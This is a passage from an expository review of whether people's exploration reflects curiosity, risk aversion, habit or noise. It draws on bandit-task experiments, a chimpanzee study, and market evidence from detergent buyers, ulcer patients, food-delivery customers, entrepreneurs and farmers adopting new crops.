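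The excess exploration with several unknown arms may partly be noise. Suppose the optimal strategy picks the arm that currently looks worse in 2 per cent of rounds, and a person follows that strategy but chooses at random between two arms in one round in ten. They will pick the worse-looking arm about 7 per cent of the time and appear to explore more than three times as much as is optimal, although they put no extra value on information. Hudja and Woods's survey reports that people choose more randomly when arms look similar. It also reports that, in their own multi-armed experiment, the model that best described the largest group of people combined learning from rewards with a bias towards the arm chosen last. The survey treats the contrast between one unknown arm and several as unresolved.

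### When the same people seek and avoid uncertainty

*Chasing Unknown Bandits*, a review, says that research on various multi-armed bandit tasks supports the prediction that people seek out uncertain options. This is hard to reconcile with the caution that Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts found. They suggest that earlier experiments found more curiosity because people had little to lose by exploring, and because the odds stayed the same, so what they learned remained useful.

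Different samples of people can't be the whole explanation. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave 236 people three bandit tasks, and 175 of them repeated the tasks six weeks later. One was the Horizon task. Another had two arms and rounds of ten choices, and its mean payoffs sometimes drifted. The third, a "restless" task, had four arms whose means drifted throughout 200 choices.

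| Task | Preference for uncertain arms, first session | Six weeks later | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.30 |
| Two-armed | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Restless | −0.41 | −0.47 | 0.51 |

Each task has its own scale, so the values in the middle columns can be compared across tasks by sign but not by size. On average, the same people sought uncertain arms in two tasks and avoided them in the third, and they did so again six weeks later.

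Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that constant change might explain this reversal, but change could either discourage or encourage exploration. Drifting payoffs make old information less useful, yet they also give people a reason to check whether a poor arm has improved. The reversal might instead come from the restless model's assumption that only estimated payoffs and uncertainty affect choices. Someone who repeats choices out of habit will keep playing the arm they know best, and under such a model this habit will look like a dislike of uncertainty.

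Another two-armed experiment separated the effects of habit and uncertainty on the choices of 56 people. The payoffs sometimes shifted without warning, and forced choices ensured that the arm with the higher expected payoff wasn't always the more familiar one. Leaving expected payoffs out of a model of people's choices lowered the average probability it gave to their actual choices by 7.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points for leaving out the tendency to repeat choices and 0.1 for leaving out the difference in uncertainty between the arms. A model that omitted repetition and reactions to surprising results overstated the influence of uncertainty.

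People in that experiment ranged from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it, and each person's attitude was similar on different days. An average close to zero can therefore hide strong preferences in both directions. The same could be true of Zhang and colleagues' participants, who as a group chose the safe and risky paths equally often.

Differences in tasks and models can thus explain much of the disagreement. The role of stakes is less certain, because the studies that paid more also differed in other ways. An experimenter could test the effect of stakes by doubling every payoff and leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

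### Do people who take more risks explore more?

There is little evidence that they do, but current measures of exploration are often too unreliable to detect a real connection. Retest reliability measures how well differences between people persist from one session to the next, with 1 meaning that they persist perfectly. In Witte and colleagues' study, model estimates of directed exploration scored between 0.30 and 0.51. A simple count of how often people switched arms scored between 0.56 and 0.69, and most of the questionnaires and memory tests scored above 0.75.

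The Horizon task did worst because it isolates information seeking by subtracting behaviour with one choice left from behaviour with six, which removes much of what is stable about a person. If each measure has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.6, the difference between them has a reliability of only (0.7 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.25. A task can therefore show clearly that people in general seek information while being a poor measure of who seeks it most.

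Correlations between tasks were also low. Directed exploration correlated at 0.39 between the two-armed and restless tasks, and at 0.12 and 0.17 between the Horizon task and the other two. Unreliable measures can't correlate strongly even when they measure the same trait. A standard correction, which divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, raises 0.39 to about 0.76 and the other two to between 0.3 and 0.45. The two-armed and restless tasks therefore seem to rank people in much the same order, although the average person seeks uncertainty in one and avoids it in the other. The correction is rough because it assumes the errors in the two tasks are unrelated.

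Witte and colleagues then simplified the models and combined the tasks to get a general measure of directed exploration. This measure was not significantly related to how much people said they explore, or to anxiety or depression. It was strongly related to working memory, so a high score may partly reflect an ability to keep track of payoffs. By contrast, Fan, Gershman and Phelps found less directed exploration among people prone to physical symptoms of anxiety, in two studies totalling 985 participants (*Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*). Witte and colleagues warn that unreliable measures and relying on a single task can produce such inconsistencies.

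Other traits could make a person look bold or cautious. Impatience reduces the value of information, and a study using the Horizon task found that temporal discounting correlates with directed but not random exploration. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers explained individual differences by people's initial assumptions about the arms. Someone who expects most untried arms to be good will explore more than someone who expects them to be bad, even if both feel the same about risk.

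Haux, Engelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees adapt their exploration to key properties of the environment*, directly compared exploration with separate measures of risk preference. They offered 15 chimpanzees two sets of four covered trays. Every tray in the safe set held a quarter of an apple. In the uncertain set, two trays each held half an apple and two were empty. The chimpanzees had a minute to open as many lids as they liked without losing any food. They then chose a set and received one of its trays at random.

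The chimpanzees opened about half of the trays on average. They were more likely to investigate the uncertain set once they had seen that its contents varied, and over time they explored more when the positions of the food kept changing. How much each animal explored was not clearly related to its attitude to risk or unknown odds, which the researchers had measured in an earlier study:

| Measure | Correlation with exploration | 95 per cent confidence interval |
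|---|---|---|
| Choices with known odds | −0.10 | −0.62 to 0.48 |
| Caregivers' ratings of risk-taking | −0.44 | −0.79 to 0.12 |
| Choices with unknown odds | 0.32 | −0.28 to 0.74 |

Each of these intervals includes a strong correlation, so the study can't rule one out. A study needs about 85 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but each of these comparisons used 13 or 14 animals. The earlier study did find that chimpanzees that took more risks when the odds were known tended to take fewer when the odds were unknown, with a correlation of −0.50. If that holds more widely, a single "risk-taking" score is unlikely to predict who will explore.

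## Evidence from markets and everyday choices

Outside the laboratory, no experimenter sets the horizon or tells people which option is safe. A shopper who always buys the same detergent may dislike risk, expect to learn too little from trying another brand, or prefer the usual one.

These explanations predict different responses to new information. Suppose a magazine test makes a shopper more certain of a rival brand's quality without changing the shopper's estimate of it. The table shows how this would affect people who each have only one reason for staying with their current brand.

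| Reason for staying | Willingness to try the rival after the test | Willingness if more purchases lie ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Knows both brands and prefers the usual one | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Dislikes doubt about quality, without planning ahead | Higher | Unchanged |
| Expects too little benefit from learning | Lower | Higher |

When buyers try new brands is also informative, since exploration should come early. Habit can be distinguished from learning because it depends on the most recent purchase, whereas buyers still know what they learned about a brand after buying another.

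Shoppers can have several motives at once, so economists fit models that contain more than one. Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, explain that the results always depend on assumptions, because sufficiently complicated differences in people's permanent tastes can reproduce any effect of past purchases on present ones. Choice data can therefore separate taste from learning only if the analyst restricts the form each can take.

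### Detergent in Sioux Falls

Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, included learning and risk aversion in one model of brand choice. They fitted the model to 51 weeks of detergent purchases by 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, whose television meters recorded which advertisements they received. The data covered seven brands, three of them new to the market.

In the model, each brand has a fixed average quality that shoppers don't know. Using a box gives a noisy signal of that quality, and an advertisement gives another. If *m* is a shopper's estimate of the quality, *v* the variance of the shopper's doubt about it and *n* the variance between one use and the next, the expected utility of a purchase, apart from its price, is

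w[m − rm² − r(v + n)]

where *w* is the weight on quality and *r* measures risk aversion. Every use or advertisement reduces *v*, so a familiar brand becomes more attractive even if its estimated quality stays the same. A shopper who plans ahead also counts the value of what a purchase may reveal, which favours unfamiliar brands.

Estimating risk aversion, *r*, requires data on shoppers who know different amounts about the brands. Ching and colleagues point out that if every shopper knew every brand's quality, an analyst couldn't distinguish risk aversion from a different scale for measuring quality. The estimate therefore comes from how choices vary with past use and advertising. Evidence that shoppers plan ahead comes from variables that matter only for later purchases, such as how often a brand advertises and how much its price varies.

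Erdem and Keane found that shoppers were averse to risk, which discouraged them from buying unfamiliar brands. Their evidence on planning was much weaker. They estimated that shoppers discount the future by a weekly factor of 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. A factor one standard error lower would give a purchase a year ahead only 37 per cent of the weight of one today, so the data could not distinguish very patient shoppers from quite impatient ones. Erdem and Keane fixed the factor at 0.995 instead.

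They also fitted a version in which shoppers learn but never buy a brand in order to learn about it. On a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better, this version scored 7,384, the forward-looking one 7,378, and a standard statistical model of brand loyalty 7,531. The two learning models gave similar estimates and predictions about marketing. Leaving out deliberate exploration made little difference here, perhaps because shoppers already had fairly precise expectations of new detergents and so had little to learn.

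Risk aversion plays a clearer role in how advertising works. Erdem and Keane simulated raising the weekly chance that a household saw an advertisement for the brand Surf from 23 to 70 per cent. Sales hardly changed for about four months, but were substantially higher after seven or eight. A single advertisement conveys little information, so it takes many to reduce doubt or change a shopper's estimate. If *r* were zero, reducing doubt would not increase a brand's immediate appeal, and it would give planners less reason to try the brand. Advertising could then raise sales only by improving shoppers' estimates of quality.

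### Ulcer drugs in Rome

In *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, Crawford and Shum (2005) followed 34,972 patients in the Rome area through 98,634 prescriptions for ulcers and similar conditions between 1990 and 1992. A drug that suits one patient may not suit another, and patients find out whether a drug suits them by taking it.

Patients seldom changed drugs. Among those who received eight prescriptions, 10 per cent switched at the second, 8.8 per cent at the third and 3.1 per cent at the fourth, and switching then became more common again. The early changes are consistent with exploration, and the later ones are consistent with patients learning that a drug didn't suit them. Neither pattern is conclusive, since a patient may also change early because the first drug worked badly.

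The model treats doctor and patient as one decision-maker who plans ahead. Each drug has an unknown effect on symptoms and another on the chance of recovery. Utility from symptom relief is exponential, and the model applies it to each prescription separately, which suits pain better than money. Apart from price, an uncertain effect on symptoms is worth the same as a sure effect of

m − ½r(v + n)

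with *m*, *v* and *n* defined as before. The estimate of *r* was 0.99, with a standard error of 0.27. For ranitidine, the market leader, a single prescription reduces *v* from 2.48 to about 0.71.

That reduction makes patients reluctant to switch drugs. For the patients with the mildest illness, ranitidine and a newer drug, omeprazole, had almost identical average effects on symptoms, at 0.927 and 0.928. If these patients took ranitidine once and then compared the two drugs on immediate symptom relief alone, about 22 per cent would prefer omeprazole. Without the penalty for risk, about half would, because half would have found ranitidine worse than expected. With the penalty, the estimated value of ranitidine has to fall below −0.09 before an untried drug looks better.

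Crawford and Shum identify risk aversion from this persistence. They argue that a first experience is as likely to disappoint as to please, so without risk aversion, patients should on average be no more likely to choose a drug after using it than before. This argument doesn't hold in general. If five drugs look equally good, a fifth of patients start on each. If half the patients on each drug have a good experience and stay, the repeat rate is 50 per cent even without risk aversion. But the observed rates ranged from 75 per cent for a group of minor drugs to 94 per cent for ranitidine, which this simple kind of learning can't easily explain.

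Patients may stay with one drug because their doctor could tell in advance that it would suit them. Crawford and Shum's model allows for this by dividing patients into four types that the doctor recognizes but the researcher doesn't, and they found similar results with other ways of dividing patients. Their model leaves out habit, which could also explain some of the persistence.

They then simulated 5,000 patients under different conditions:

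| Simulation | Average discounted utility | Different drugs per patient |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | −28.7 | 1.4 |
| Patients know how well each drug suits them | −26.4 | 1.9 |
| Patients must stay on their first drug | −30.6 | 1 |
| Doctors can't distinguish the types of patient | −31.9 | 1.6 |

Patients who can learn from experience come fairly close to the result they would get with full knowledge. With that knowledge, ranitidine's share of prescriptions would fall from 60 to 22 per cent, so much of its lead comes from patients' uncertainty about the alternatives.

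The third simulation removes exploration, but it also prevents patients from leaving a drug that has already failed them, which even someone with no interest in information would want to do. The second removes doubt, which eliminates the reason to explore and part of the penalty for risk. None of the simulations makes patients indifferent to risk, and setting *r* to zero wouldn't achieve this, because *r* also determines how much symptoms matter. Crawford and Shum did estimate a version with a separate coefficient for the risk penalty and obtained almost the same value.

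### Ordering dinner

Choosing a restaurant resembles laboratory bandit problems, since a bad meal does little harm and another choice soon follows. In 2019 Eric Schulz and co-authors analysed 1,613,967 orders that 195,333 customers placed with an online food delivery service. They found that uncertainty about a restaurant made customers more likely to order from it than its expected quality alone would predict. Customers also used restaurants' features to judge which untried ones were promising, and adjusted how much they explored to the average quality of restaurants in their city.

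The last result doesn't require any interest in information, because an untried restaurant is a better bet where most restaurants are good. The effect of uncertainty is stronger evidence for exploration, but the researchers had to infer what each customer believed. A customer may also order from somewhere new because of a discount, a prominent place on the screen or a guest's request. Someone who had pizza yesterday may want noodles today, whatever they know about either restaurant. Randomizing the order in which restaurants appear would help control for screen position, but a taste for variety would remain.

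The apparent contrast with detergent may come more from the products than from the customers. Restaurants differ more than detergents do, so customers learn more from trying a new one. The food data also don't separately measure risk aversion, so customers could dislike uncertain meals and still order them when the information seems worth it.

### Starting a business

Economists have long used attitudes to risk to explain why people start businesses. Earlier studies found that business owners earned less than comparable employees and had less certain incomes. Novák and Willems recount that a common explanation was that people who start businesses are less averse to risk.

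Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that earlier estimates of the average and spread of entrepreneurs' earnings were biased because they ignored the option to give up. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year for ten years. One business in four earns its owner $90,000 a year and the rest earn $30,000, and the owner finds out which kind it is after a year. In the first year, owners average $45,000, less than employees. But those who fail can return to a job and earn $480,000 over the decade, while those who succeed earn $900,000. The average is $585,000, compared with $500,000 for someone who stays in the job throughout. If owners could never close a bad business, they would average only $450,000.

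A survey of everyone who owns a business at a given moment would mislead in the other direction. If the same number of people start a business each year, the owners surveyed would average about $76,000, because the successful ones remain for ten years and the others for one. Only a study that follows people through their careers, including those who quit, can give the right figure.

Manso followed people in a long-running American survey. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, the final sample had 5,415 people, almost 52 per cent of spells in business lasted less than two years, and people who had been self-employed earned slightly more over their lifetimes than those who had not. Dillon and Stanton's *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* found that moves between paid work and self-employment are common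 and consistent with people experimenting to learn what they can earn.

Newer evidence weakens the original puzzle further. In *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) found from American tax records that self-employed people had significantly higher average incomes and steeper income growth than matched employees. They also found that uninsurable risk played only a limited role in the choice to start a business. An earlier version of the paper reports stable rates of entry and exit, even during the Great Recession.

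These averages are less informative about a typical new owner. Earlier surveys focused on the typical self-employed person, whereas Bhandari and colleagues study the typical dollar earned in self-employment. In the example above, the quarter of owners who succeed earn 91 per cent of all business income, so studying the typical dollar mostly means studying those owners.

If owners earn more on average, economists can explain why anyone starts a business without assuming unusual tolerance of risk, but attitudes to risk can still matter. In the example, three in four owners fail, and those who fail end up $20,000 worse off than if they had stayed in the job. With exponential utility of total earnings, someone who would pay more than about $2,800 to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose $20,000 should keep the job, despite the large average gain from trying.

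The data on earnings and exit can't fully separate the two accounts. Frequent early exits suggest that owners learn something, but not that they started in order to learn, since overconfident people would also leave once the results disappointed them. A guaranteed right to return to a previous job should encourage entry under either account, because it makes a trial easier to abandon and less risky. Age doesn't separate the accounts either, because young people have longer to use what they learn but may also be more tolerant of risk.

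Direct measures of risk attitudes give mixed results. Novák and Willems cite some studies that found no significant effect on entry and one in which risk-averse people were less likely to become self-employed. They suggest that the results may be mixed because risk-averse people sometimes experiment more, as their theorem states, but differences in samples and measures could also be the reason.

Kim, Terlaak and Yu (2023), in *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, consider the debate about entrepreneurs' risk preferences unresolved and explain moves in and out of entrepreneurship without assuming any special preference. In their simulations, people whose business disappoints them look at how employees are doing and take a job if those employees seem satisfied. They may return to business if employment no longer looks better. A person can therefore alternate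 between the two without any change in attitude to risk. The simulations show that this process could produce such careers, but they don't measure how many real careers it explains.

### Farmers and new crops

Researchers can learn more by measuring attitudes to risk separately and then comparing them with real decisions. Elaine Liu did this in a 2013 study of Chinese cotton farmers. She used an experiment to measure their preferences and a survey to find out when they first planted Bt cotton, which is genetically modified to resist insects. Farmers who were more averse to risk or to losses adopted it later, while those who gave too much weight to small probabilities adopted it earlier.

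Cautious farmers may still have wanted information when they delayed. A farmer who waits can learn from the neighbours' harvests without risking a crop, much as the chooser with an outside expert did in Pourbabaee's model. Liu also measured preferences about a decade after the farmers first faced the decision, so good or bad harvests in between could have changed those preferences.

Aversion to unknown odds can speed up the adoption of a new technology. Bradford Barham and co-authors reported in 2014 that American grain farmers who were more averse to ambiguity adopted genetically modified corn sooner, but found no such effect for soybeans. The modified corn could protect against insects, whose damage is hard to predict, so the familiar seed may have been the more uncertain choice for these farmers.
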